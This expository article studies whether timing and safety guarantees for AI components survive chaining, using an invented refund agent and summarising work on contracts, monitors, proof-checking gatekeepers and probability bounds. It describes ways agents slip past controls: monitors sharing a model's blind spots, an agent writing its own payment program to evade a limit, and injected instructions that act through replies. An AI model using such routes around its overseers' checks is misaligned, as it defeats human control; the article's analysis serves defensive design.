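# Whether timing and safety guarantees for AI components survive when the components are chained together

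## What a component guarantee says and what chaining changes

A compound AI system is software in which several components, such as language models, search tools and ordinary programs, pass work to one another. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes a large one at Salesforce, the business-software company, where one user question can set off three to five model calls and the models handle about 722,000 calls on an average day. Researchers often evaluate such components one at a time. Long before language models existed, engineers working on aircraft, spacecraft and databases studied whether results for individual components still hold when the components run together. Language models make this question harder to answer because the same input does not always produce the same output or take the same time.

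### Terms

A component is a part of a system that has its own inputs and outputs. It can be a model, a tool, a monitor or an ordinary program. A monitor inspects another component's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them or raise an alarm. A pipeline connects components, in a line or with branches, so that the output of one becomes input to another.

A guarantee states a property of a component or system, the conditions under which the property holds and, if it is not certain to hold, its probability. Engineers often write these as a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which a component meets its contract if it delivers the guarantee in every environment that satisfies the assumption. The component can behave in any way in other environments and still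 meet the contract.

A property is compositional if the guarantees of the parts and the way they are connected are enough to show that the whole has it. Weight is one example, since the weight of an aircraft is the sum of the weights of its parts. Freedom from deadlock is generally not compositional, as locks show. A lock lets only one program at a time use a record, and if two programs each hold a lock while waiting for the other's, both wait forever, even though each lock works correctly. Sifakis, in *Toward a System Design Science*, uses locks to show that a combination of correct solutions can be unsafe. He adds that particular protocols do build deadlock-free systems from deadlock-free parts, although there is no general theory of how to do so. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two AI agents can sometimes reach a forbidden goal together even when neither can reach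 it alone.

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole airplanes and engines because, as Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems?*, it has to consider how components interact in a specific system. For systems that contain AI models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists how to get from evidence about components to claims about the system as an open research problem.

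### Three forms of guarantee

Some guarantees apply to every run that meets their conditions. For example, if a payment program is guaranteed never to pay more than the approved amount, a single overpayment in such a run proves the guarantee false.

Other guarantees hold with a stated probability. If a model is guaranteed to decide correctly on 99% of requests, a single wrong decision doesn't refute the guarantee, but an error count over many requests can. The guarantee must also state which requests it covers, because 99% of routine requests and 99% of disputed ones are different claims. Components built by machine learning usually have guarantees of this form. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, a conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is a set of training examples,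 which never covers every possible input.

A third form adds a deadline by which the right output has to arrive. Salesforce's chat agents, for example, have a target response time of five to eight seconds. A deadline can be strict or statistical. An airbag controller has to meet its deadline every time, while a chat service may only need a limit on its tail latency, such as the response time that 99% of requests stay below.

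The form of a guarantee matters for composition. Rushby observes that engineers are good at predicting a system's behaviour from its components when "most of the time" is good enough, as with a laptop that occasionally locks up. They are much worse at predicting properties that must hold all the time. When such a property fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected.

### A refund agent

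An invented example will serve throughout. An online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests, and the agent has four components.

| Component | Task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Reads the customer's account record | Always returns an exact copy of the record as the database held it at the moment of reading |
| Language model | Decides whether a refund is due | Decides correctly on 99% of requests, both when a refund is due and when it is not |
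| Monitor model | Reviews the decision; no money moves unless it agrees | Judges correctly on 95% of requests, both when a refund is due and when it is not |
| Payment tool | Pays the refund | Pays exactly the approved amount within two seconds of the order |

The shop wants the whole agent to pay almost no money to people who are not owed it and to give the customer an outcome within eight seconds, but neither result follows from the table.

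### Four ways the whole can fail

Suppose the shop moves purchases older than two years to an archive. The retriever still returns an exact copy of the record, but the record no longer contains every past refund. The developers measured the language model's 99% on complete records, so its guarantee depends on the records being complete, and no component ensures that they are. The record shows no earlier refund, so the model approves a second one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a similar failure. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, and the software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut the engines down too early, although both the legs and the software worked as intended. One remedy is to write the assumptions down. *Understanding as an Explicit and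 Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers ship each model with its assumptions of use and the obligations these place on whoever builds it into a system, as suppliers of railway and car components already do.

Failures can also coincide. Take 1,000 requests where no refund is due. The language model wrongly approves 10 of them, and the monitor wrongly approves 50. If the two sets of errors are independent, the monitor catches 95% of the model's mistakes, and about one request in 2,000 ends in a bad payment. But the 10 may all lie among the 50, perhaps because the same kind of forged receipt causes both errors. The monitor then catches none of the model's mistakes, and one request in 100 ends in a bad payment, even though both accuracy figures are still correct. When two components fail on the same input, this is called a co-failure. Co-failures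 also occur in machines without software. Dulac and colleagues cite a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off the newly installed oil plugs in every engine.

Delays also add up. If the retriever needs one second, the language model four, the monitor two and the payment tool two, each may be within its own limit while the end-to-end latency, the time from the customer's request to the outcome, is nine seconds. This sum is less reliable when components share resources. If the language model and the monitor use the same graphics processor, a long answer for one customer can delay the review of another's refund, so times measured on an idle machine no longer apply. Engineers call this interference, meaning delay or changed behaviour in a component because others share its hardware, data or queue. Prasad measured delays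 adding up at Salesforce after 15 idle minutes, when the servers had to load the models again. The slowest model took about 150 seconds to start, but the first answer took about 180 because that model had to wait for the output of another that needed 30. With all models already loaded, and running in parallel where possible, coordination added only 45 to 80 milliseconds to the slowest call. The delay from chaining therefore depends on which components must wait for which, and on whether their models are already loaded.

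The last failure can occur without any error or unusual delay. The retriever reads the record at noon and finds no earlier refund. Three seconds later, an employee on the phone with the same customer pays the refund by hand. Six seconds after noon, the agent pays it again. The record was accurate when the retriever read it, the decision was right for that record, and the payment was prompt. The failure comes from the check-to-use gap, the time between verifying a condition and acting on it, during which the condition can change. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that a controller, human or automated, acts on its model of the process it controls, and that accidents happen when the action suits a state that no longer exists or never did. Drawing on about 40 years of practice, she judges an incorrect process model to be the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control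 actions, though the column gives no counts.

### Fixed tasks and stochastic components

All four failures can occur in a pipeline of ordinary programs. Much of the theory about such pipelines concerns fixed tasks. A fixed task always gives the same output for the same input, and its running time on given hardware has a known upper bound, called the worst-case execution time. The payment tool is nearly a fixed task, but the language model is a stochastic component, meaning that its output, running time or both vary between runs on the same input.

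A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token. Outputs can still vary between runs, although in principle they should then repeat exactly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and the smaller llama3.1-8b less than a tenth. The differences can affect the substance of an answer as well as its wording. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to find the faulty lines in computer programs, 13 times per program at temperature zero. On one set of programs, the models named different lines between runs in 42% to 65% of cases,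 depending on the model. On another set, they did so in 71% to 87%.

Much of this variation comes from the server rather than the model. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that a server groups many users' requests into batches, whose size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. A customer's outcome from the refund agent could therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so interference can affect the output as well as the timing. Routines whose results do not depend on batch size can remove this variation, but they run more slowly. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 distinct answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt, and 1,000 identical answers after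 switching to such routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34%, down from 61.5% in the original version. The routines make answers repeatable but not necessarily correct, so a model that wrongly approves a given request will do so every time.

Running time varies more than output, because each additional token takes more time. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. For a single prompt, the 99th-percentile length was on average almost 11 times the median. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) also found that some answers to the same prompt were much longer than usual, in tasks including mathematics and coding. If the refund model followed the same pattern and usually answered in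 two seconds, about one answer in 100 would take 20 seconds or more. A model that only has to return "yes" or "no" would vary far less than one holding an open conversation. Developers can also limit the number of tokens, but the server then cuts off longer answers before they are complete.

### Series and redundant arrangements

A series arrangement works only if every component succeeds, while a redundant arrangement needs only one component, or a set number of them, to succeed. The language model and the monitor are redundant when no refund is due, because one correct rejection stops the payment. They are in series when a refund is due, because both must approve the payment.

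Co-failure slightly reduces the number of wrongly refused refunds but increases the number of bad payments. Suppose that among 1,000 customers who are owed a refund, the language model wrongly refuses 10 and the monitor wrongly refuses 50. If the errors never overlap, 60 customers go unpaid, but if the 10 are among the 50, only 50 do. Among 1,000 customers who are owed nothing, the same overlap in wrong approvals raises the number of bad payments from none to 10. A shop that looked only at complaints from unpaid customers would see the overlap as a small improvement.

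Two components may also fail together because they receive the same bad input. Rushby analysed the self-checking pair, a standard device in aircraft electronics, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. The pair is known to fail if both processors make the same mistake. His analysis showed that it also depends on the part that distributes the input, since a wrong value sent to both processors produces two matching wrong results. In the refund agent, the retriever supplies the input. If the monitor relies on the same incomplete record as the language model, its agreement is weak evidence that the refund is due.

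### What a proof, a test and an accident report can show

A proof applies only to the model it was carried out on. In an example from Rushby's analysis, a faulty distributor might send two different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result, so comparing the results would detect nothing. Analysts often simplify the model by replacing the real calculation with something like "add one", which never gives the same result for two different inputs. The flaw then disappears from the model but remains in the design. Leveson goes further and argues that formal verification can only show that two formal models are consistent with each other. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct and complete safety requirements. That is a strong reason to examine requirements, but we can't tell from those accidents how many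 others verification prevented.

An experiment provides direct evidence only about the cases it tests. Leveson cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for one aircraft collision-avoidance system, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Results extend to other cases only if the tested ones resemble them, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment for some learned components, particularly those meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

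An accident report covers one event, so it can establish that a sequence of failures is possible but not how often to expect it. No amount of successful testing can rule out such a sequence. Leveson writes that in virtually every accident she has examined, the system's risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not occur. Because her sample contains only systems that had accidents, it is good evidence that such assessments can miss the failure that matters, but it cannot show how often they do.

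## Proofs that guarantees combine, and proofs that they do not

A contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees. Engineers have an exact rule for combining two contracts to work out what the pair guarantees and what its surroundings must still provide. The rule treats guarantees as certain, so guarantees that hold only with some probability need separate rules.

### How two contracts combine

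In this theory, a behaviour is a complete record of one run, including what the surroundings did. An assumption A and a guarantee G are both sets of behaviours. Under the standard definition, as stated in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a component meets the contract (A, G) if each of its behaviours lies in G or outside A.

It helps to add every behaviour outside A to G. Exactly the same components meet the contract as before. With both contracts in this form, the combined contract is:

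- Guarantee: G1 and G2
- Assumption: (A1 and A2) or not (G1 and G2)

The guarantees are the easy part to combine. When two components run together, any behaviour of the combined system is a behaviour of both components, so it lies in both G1 and G2.

The combined assumption is longer because each component can supply part of what the other needs. The surroundings only have to make A1 and A2 true in runs where both components meet their contracts. If a component breaks its contract, "not (G1 and G2)" is true, so the combined assumption still holds. A run that satisfies both the combined assumption and the combined guarantee must satisfy A1, A2, G1 and G2, so each component delivers what it originally guaranteed.

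In the refund agent, the retriever assumes nothing and guarantees an exact copy of the stored record. The language model assumes that it receives an exact copy and that the stored record lists every past refund. We suppose for now that it guarantees a correct decision whenever both assumptions hold. When the two contracts are combined, the retriever's guarantee satisfies the first assumption. Neither component guarantees that the record is complete, so the combined contract keeps the second assumption, and the shop has to meet it.

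| Stored record | Copy | Decision | Who did not do their part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Exact | Right | Nobody |
| Complete | Exact | Wrong | The language model |
| Complete | Altered | Wrong | The retriever |
| Incomplete | Exact | Wrong | The shop |

In the last row, the shop has moved old purchases to an archive. Both components meet their contracts and the pair meets the combined contract, but the customer still receives a second refund. The proof is still correct, and it is useful in practice because the assumption now appears in the whole agent's contract, where whoever plans the archive can find it.

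The same calculation shows the check-to-use gap. Whether a refund is due depends on the record at the time of payment, but the retriever only guarantees a copy from when it read the record. The model's contract must therefore also assume that nobody else pays the refund in between. No component guarantees this, so the shop has to ensure it too.

Contracts can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues built software that tests whether all the contracts for an agent can apply and be satisfied at once. For example, a rule that allows at most five calls to a tool conflicts with one that requires more than seven. When the test fails, the software looks for the smallest groups of contracts that cannot all be satisfied. It reports a conflict only if the assumptions in a group can all be true at once, because contracts that never apply together cannot conflict.

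### When components rely on each other

Suppose one component controls a number x, another controls a number y, and both numbers start at 0. The first component guarantees that x stays at 0, assuming y does, and the second guarantees that y stays at 0, assuming x does. Since each component supplies what the other assumes, it seems to follow that both numbers stay at 0.

The combination rule does not support that conclusion. If both numbers change to 1, both assumptions are false, so both components meet their contracts. The combined assumption requires the surroundings to prevent this, and they can't, because only the components control x and y.

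The reasoning becomes sound if the guarantees also cover the order of events. Suppose each component keeps its number at 0 for at least one step longer than the other number has been at 0. Both numbers start at 0, so both are still 0 after one step, then after two, and so on forever.

This argument fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the refund model waits for the monitor's comment before finalising its decision, and the monitor waits for the final decision before commenting. Both components can meet their contracts even though the customer never receives a decision.

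Whether guarantees combine depends on how they can fail. A safety property, which guarantees that nothing bad happens, can only fail at a particular moment, so a proof can show that no first failure is possible. A liveness property, which guarantees that something good eventually happens, has no particular moment of failure because the good thing might still happen later.

Xiao and colleagues' monitor can reject an excessive refund as soon as the agent proposes it. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, however, the monitor can't record a failure until the session ends, because the confirmation could still arrive. The researchers prove that, for safety properties, live monitoring and a later check of the recording give the same result on whether the guarantee failed, provided the assumption held throughout the session.

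Adding a deadline to a promise that something will eventually happen turns it into a safety property. "The customer gets an outcome within eight seconds of the request" fails at a definite moment, so it can be combined in the same way as a spending limit. But the deadline must be measured from an event outside the loop in which the components wait for each other. If the monitor must comment within a second of the model's decision, and the model must decide within a second of the comment, both can meet their deadlines by never starting. If both deadlines are measured from the customer's request and neither component acts, at least one breaks its contract, and the shop can see which.

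### Checking actions instead of the model

Nobody can currently prove that a language model will always decide correctly. Three works from 2026 avoid this problem by placing the guarantee where the agent's actions take effect. The refund model may answer differently on each run, but an ordinary program that inspects every payment order can ensure that no refund exceeds a limit. Such a guarantee holds on every run, as long as the program can check the property in question.

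Xiao and colleagues write such properties as rules about the order, number and content of an agent's tool calls. In one example, the contract requires approval before any refund and limits the amount to $42. When the agent proposes a $50 refund, the checker rejects the call before any money moves.

They tested the method on a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

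| Safeguard | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 91% |
| Procedure written into the prompt | 94% | 64% |
| Another language model judging each call | 98% | 24% |
| Contract checker | 98% | 90% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's score on forbidden requests fell from 94% to 45%. The checker's score stayed at 98%, so the guarantee did not depend on the quality of the model. The agent was less useful with the weaker model, completing 68% of permitted requests under the checker, down from 90%.

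The checker can only enforce rules that somebody has written. It caught about 75% of 5,435 recordings of unsafe behaviour from the same benchmark, and the researchers attribute most of the misses to violations that the contracts did not cover. It caught only 55% of 95 unsafe recordings of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The 98% in the live test is therefore a poor guide to the share of violations such contracts catch in general.

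Some harm also never passes through a tool. The researchers replayed attacks on 22 models. These attacks hid instructions in text that the agent would read. Using contracts written without knowledge of the attacks, the checker reduced their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that the checker missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these attacks worked through the agent's written reply.

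The method also relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully. Xiao and colleagues do not prove that the contracts of several agents combine, and list this as future work. Two of the three authors belong to Sponsio Labs, and their implementation builds on its open-source software.

### Proofs attached to each action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an AI agent to prove that each action is acceptable before the action can run. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip. The two sides agree on conditions, including a budget of €2,000 and a rule that the family's passport goes only to the designated consulate. Each tool comes with a model of all the states that could arise while it runs, and the agent must attach a formal proof that the conditions hold in every such state. A gatekeeping program checks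 the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

The agent has to find a proof, which can be difficult. The gatekeeper only has to check it, which is much easier, so the gatekeeper can remain simple. The agent can also choose its bookings one at a time, without proving its whole plan in advance, as long as it proves that each booking keeps the total within budget.

The main theorem is that the conditions hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. This includes an agent that is trying to break them. The theorem depends on four assumptions, none of which concerns the agent:

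- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models cover everything that the tools can actually do.
- The contract starts in a state that satisfies the conditions, and the gatekeeper's own control routine preserves them.
- The gatekeeper runs as specified.

The assumption about the models is the hardest to satisfy because it concerns outside services that the gatekeeper does not control. If a hotel adds a fee that the booking tool's model leaves out, the family can exceed its budget even though every proof was valid. Ciliberto and colleagues also distinguish the gatekeeper's records from what actually happens. A ledger that shows spending within budget protects the family only if it accounts for everything the hotel can charge.

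Their system addresses the check-to-use gap. An agent bases its proof on a view of the system that may be out of date by the time the tool runs, so the proof has to cover every state that could arise within a set number of control steps after that view. The gatekeeper refuses the call once that number has passed. For the refund agent, the model of the surroundings would have to include an employee who might pay the same refund by phone. The agent could then no longer prove from an earlier reading that the refund was still unpaid, and the gatekeeper would block the payment. To issue refunds, the shop would have to prevent the second payment another way, such as by locking the record.

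The system also uses a deadline to ensure that the contract ends, though no theorem guarantees that the family gets its trip. If the agent proves before the deadline that it has made the bookings and obtained the visa, the gatekeeper releases the agency's €300 fee. Otherwise, the gatekeeper returns the fee to the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues package tools, models and proofs into reusable modules. When developers combine two modules, they can keep the existing proofs only if running the modules together causes no effects beyond those each proof allowed for. For example, a merchant might charge for an earlier payment while a booking is in progress. If the payment module's model already includes late charges, this causes no problem. Otherwise, the developers have to revise the model or verify the two modules together. The researchers trace this requirement to work by Jones in 1983 and by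 Abadi and Lamport in 1995.

One of their modules writes each payment instruction in a register before sending it, because the payment provider could charge the account as soon as the message arrives. The researchers prove that the register always contains every instruction sent, as long as nothing else alters the register and no other route can send instructions. An employee who can pay refunds by hand provides another route, so the proof would not apply to the refund agent. The work covers one agent under one contract, and even when modules combine, each new contract needs its own proof that it starts correctly and that its conditions express what the parties want.

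### Seven conditions for a chain of controls

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies longer chains, in which one security control passes its result to the next. In its example, a gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". An adapter is then supposed to translate that name into the merchant's bank account, but it inserts an attacker's account instead. The adapter's signature is genuine, the payment tool is on the approved list, and the final permit matches the altered order exactly. The payment goes through because no control checked that the account belonged to merchant 9.

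They give seven conditions that are together sufficient to prevent such failures. The right-hand column applies each one to the refund agent.

| Condition | What it requires | How the refund agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | A trusted issuer authorised the task and set its limits | The agent starts a refund that nobody authorised |
| Contract compatibility | Earlier steps establish whatever later steps assume | The model needs a complete record, but no step ensures one |
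| Context continuity | Security details change only under a rule that another party can verify | A step swaps the customer's account number |
| No added authority | No step widens its own permissions or relies on untrusted data without separate approval | Text on a forged receipt raises the refund limit |
| Same action throughout | The permit and the payment tool refer to the identical action | The permit is for $40 and the tool pays $400 |
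| Fresh approval | The tool rechecks the permit just before acting | The agent uses one permit twice |
| Complete mediation | Every route to the effect passes through the check | An employee can pay outside the system |

Zheng and Yang prove that if all seven conditions hold and nobody breaks the cryptography, every protected action has a verifiable chain of evidence leading back to an authorised task, even if an attacker controls the language model. They also prove that a single unchecked route to an action defeats the guarantee.

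The theorem covers only authorisation, and accuracy depends on trusted parties. If the trusted directory lists the wrong bank account for merchant 9, the system will produce a complete chain of evidence for a payment to the wrong person.

Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 generated attacks, covering 32 types of fault in four fields, including payments and email. None of the attacks succeeded, and the prototype completed all 700 harmless tasks. They compared it with a system that checked each action at the gateway and tied the final permit to the exact action. Against that system, 65.6% of the attacks succeeded, because nothing linked the action the gateway had approved to the one on the permit.

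That comparison is the more informative result because it shows that two sensible controls can leave a large gap between them. The prototype's perfect score shows only that it enforces its own rules. Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the checks, and the test involved no language model. They state that the result does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The payments were simulated in memory, whereas a real payment provider can fail halfway through a transaction. Zheng and Yang are co-founders of ZAST.AI, which shares the copyright in the code.

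### A counterexample with three elements

The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* uses a simple model of an agent, consisting of a set of abilities and rules by which some abilities lead to others. An agent is safe if it cannot reach a forbidden ability, however many times it applies the rules.

The counterexample has two ordinary abilities, u1 and u2, and a forbidden ability, f. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together lead to f. An agent with only u1 is safe because it cannot reach f, and so is an agent with only u2. If the two agents work together, they have both abilities and can reach f. In the online shop, u1 might be the ability to change the account that receives refunds, and u2 the ability to approve them. Neither ability alone is enough to steal money, but together the agents can approve a refund and send it to the wrong account.

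The counterexample depends on a rule that requires two abilities at once. If every rule required only one, any ability the pair reached could be traced back to a single starting ability, and the agent with that starting ability could have reached the same result alone.

The author, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ, presents this as, to his knowledge, the first formal proof of its kind for combinations of AI capabilities. He concedes that the underlying phenomenon was already familiar in logic and the theory of concurrent processes. Security researchers have also studied for decades how attackers combine minor permissions into major ones. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods for checking combined systems, so Spera has an interest in the conclusion that checking components separately is inadequate. This interest matters more for the paper's empirical claims than for the proof,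 which is short enough for readers to verify themselves.

Spera also counted how often such joint dependencies occur. He examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public datasets and found that 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) had at least one step that needed several abilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sequences by hand. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more datasets.

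The 42.6% figure includes harmless dependencies, so it does not estimate how many systems are unsafe. In the paper's travel example, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, which is a harmless combination. The figure does show that the structure behind the counterexample is common in tool use, so the counterexample matters in practice.

### A general limit on prediction

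Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make a broader claim about agents that can write and run programs. They argue that whether such an agent will ever run a given dangerous program, or another that behaves identically, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every agent.

The question becomes decidable when agents have limited memory and running time, as real agents do. Franco and Gershenson argue that it is then PSPACE-complete, even if the agent's full description is known. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. Like Spera, Franco and Gershenson conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

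These results concern methods that must work for every agent, so a particular agent with restricted tools may still be easy to check. For example, the refund agent's payment tool accepts only an account and an amount, and a simple program can check whether the amount is below a limit.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The counterexample refutes the inference that two agents are safe together because each passed a safety check alone. A contract also records the assumptions under which an agent passed. The agent that approves refunds is safe on the assumption that no agent working with it can change the account that receives them. Before connecting the agents, an engineer can compare their contracts and see that this assumption fails.

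*Safety is Non-Compositional* concludes more broadly that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee, however carefully engineers design the components. This is correct if the individual checks ignore what other components might supply. It is too strong for contracts, which state what each component needs from the others and require someone to check that those needs are met.

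Spera's paper proves that, within its model, checking a group's combined abilities is enough to determine whether the group is safe. The check takes time proportional to the size of the list of abilities and rules. Spera regards contracts as a different approach because they verify a fixed arrangement of components, while his method also covers agents that keep acquiring abilities. This matters in practice because adding one tool to an agent can invalidate assumptions that held earlier.

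Both approaches depend on people writing a correct description. If nobody lists the rule that u1 and u2 lead to f, Spera's check will pass the unsafe pair. Similarly, the travel agent's proofs fail if a tool's model omits a fee, and the guarantee for a chain of controls fails if someone overlooks a route to payment. No theorem in these works can prove that a description is complete.

The undecidability result is also compatible with the positive ones. It rules out a method that gives the right answer about every agent, but not a checker that may refuse harmless actions. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their gatekeeper can block a call that would not have broken the contract. The guarantee survives because the gatekeeper refuses to run any action that has not been proved safe, without having to decide whether the action is actually safe.

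How hard this approach is to apply depends on the tools. A limit on refunds is easy to enforce when the payment tool is the only way to move money. If developers also give the agent a general programming environment and the shop's payment credentials, the agent can write its own payment program and bypass the limit. The contract for the payment tool still holds, but it no longer limits what the agent can spend.

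## Probability rules for chains of stochastic components

The refund model decides correctly on 99% of requests and the monitor on 95%. When a refund is due, both must approve it, so they are in series. The share of customers who get the refunds they are due depends on how often the two err on the same requests, which can't be calculated from these percentages alone. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the errors are independent, and upper and lower limits if it is unknown whether they are independent.

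### Components in series

The chance that two components both succeed equals the chance that the first succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds on the requests where the first did. This is the chain rule. It holds for any components and extends to any number of them:

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Testing the components separately doesn't measure these conditional probabilities. The product rule replaces each one with the component's overall success rate, which gives p1 × p2 × … × pm. The replacement is correct if each component succeeds equally often whether or not the earlier ones succeeded. For the refund agent, the product is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so 59.5 out of every 1,000 customers who are owed a refund would not receive it.

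In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state the independence condition for agents that hand work to one another. Given a sound handoff, the second agent's chance of success must not depend on whether the first agent succeeded. They consider this implausible when the writer and reviewer are the same model with different prompts, because the two copies have the same blind spots. They also measured such pairs, and the results contradict the condition.

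The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after two mathematicians, require no independence:

max(0, p1 + … + pm − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

The upper limit holds because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable component. The lower limit is the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same request, so the chain's success rate is one minus the sum of their failure rates. For the refund agent, the limits are 0.94 and 0.95, which match the 60 and 50 unpaid customers per 1,000 in the earlier example.

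| | Four components at 0.99 | Four components at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.961 | 0.316 |
| Lower limit without independence | 0.960 | 0 |
| Upper limit without independence | 0.99 | 0.75 |

At 0.99, the product is only about 0.0006 above the lower limit, because independent components that each fail 1% of the time rarely fail together. At 0.75, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if each of the four components fails on a different quarter of the requests, to 75%, if all four fail on the same quarter.

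As Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, the lower limit for a chain of m components is zero whenever their average success rate is at most 1 − 1/m. A longer chain needs more reliable components to keep the limit above zero. For 100 components at 0.99, the product is 0.366 if they are independent, but the lower limit is zero. Engineers who need a lower limit can ignore independence when they connect a few very reliable components, but not when they build long agent pipelines.

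### Shared failures in series and redundant arrangements

The error in the product rule has an exact formula for two components. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both components succeed, so its average is the probability that both succeed. The covariance of two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It follows that:

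- P(both succeed) = p1 × p2 + covariance
- P(both fail) = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) + covariance

The covariance is the same in both lines because exchanging success and failure reverses both scores, and the two changes of sign cancel.

If the covariance is positive, the components succeed together and fail together more often than independent ones would. The product rule then underestimates both probabilities, so its reliability estimate is too low for a series arrangement and too high for a redundant one.

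Suppose the monitor fails on half of the requests that the language model gets wrong. In every 1,000 requests, the model errs on 10, the monitor errs on 50, and both err on 5.

| Per 1,000 requests | Product rule | Half of the model's failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Refund due, but not paid (series) | 59.5 | 55 |
| No refund due, but paid (redundant) | 0.5 | 5 |

The covariance is 0.0045, so both rows change by 4.5 requests. That reduces the number of unpaid customers by about 8% but multiplies the number of bad payments by ten. Joint failures would be so rare under independence that even a small covariance can account for most of them.

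Without knowing how the two components' failures are related, the shop can only say that both fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails overall. The limit is therefore 10 bad payments per 1,000, the same as without a monitor. To claim any benefit from the monitor, the shop needs evidence about which errors the two components share.

Bhardwaj and colleagues say the multiplied figure errs in the unsafe direction. By their own theorem, positive dependence causes that error only in redundant arrangements. For components in series, the product is too optimistic if the covariance is negative. This could happen if the language model struggled with long records and the monitor with short ones, since each would then fail on requests that the other handled well.

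With three or more components, knowing how every pair performs together is not enough to determine the probability that all of them succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which each of three components succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The probability that all three succeed can be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. Measuring how larger groups perform together narrows the range, and Bhardwaj and colleagues build reliability certificates from such measurements.

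### A three-layer proposal for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to the safety checks around an agent. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms and bring water to anyone who needs it.

| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the camera on |
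| Operational | After observing them, before moving | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | During movement | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer has a contract that holds with some probability, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so the layers are in series. By the chain rule, the probability of safety is the probability that the user layer succeeds, times the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, times the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both have.

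Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, informed by published results for similar components. The chain's success rate is at least 0.77 without assuming independence, and 0.787, the product of the three rates, if the components are independent. If the earlier checks removed plans that later layers would have handled badly, the later rates might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, for an overall rate of 0.857. Nobody measured these conditional rates, so the gain is hypothetical.

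One of their formulas gives an upper limit on safety, although they present it as a lower limit. It is meant to raise the lower limit of 0.77 by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. A task on which all three layers fail is subtracted three times, once per layer, and added back three times, once per pair, so the formula counts it as safe. If all three layers failed on the same 10% of tasks, the formula would give 100% safety when the true figure is 90%. In the robot example, it gives 0.830, higher than the exact 0.826 that they calculate from the same failure rates.

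They also argue that any adequate design needs at least three layers. The argument rests on three requirements:

- The design must confirm that a plan is authorised before execution begins, without using observations of the surroundings.
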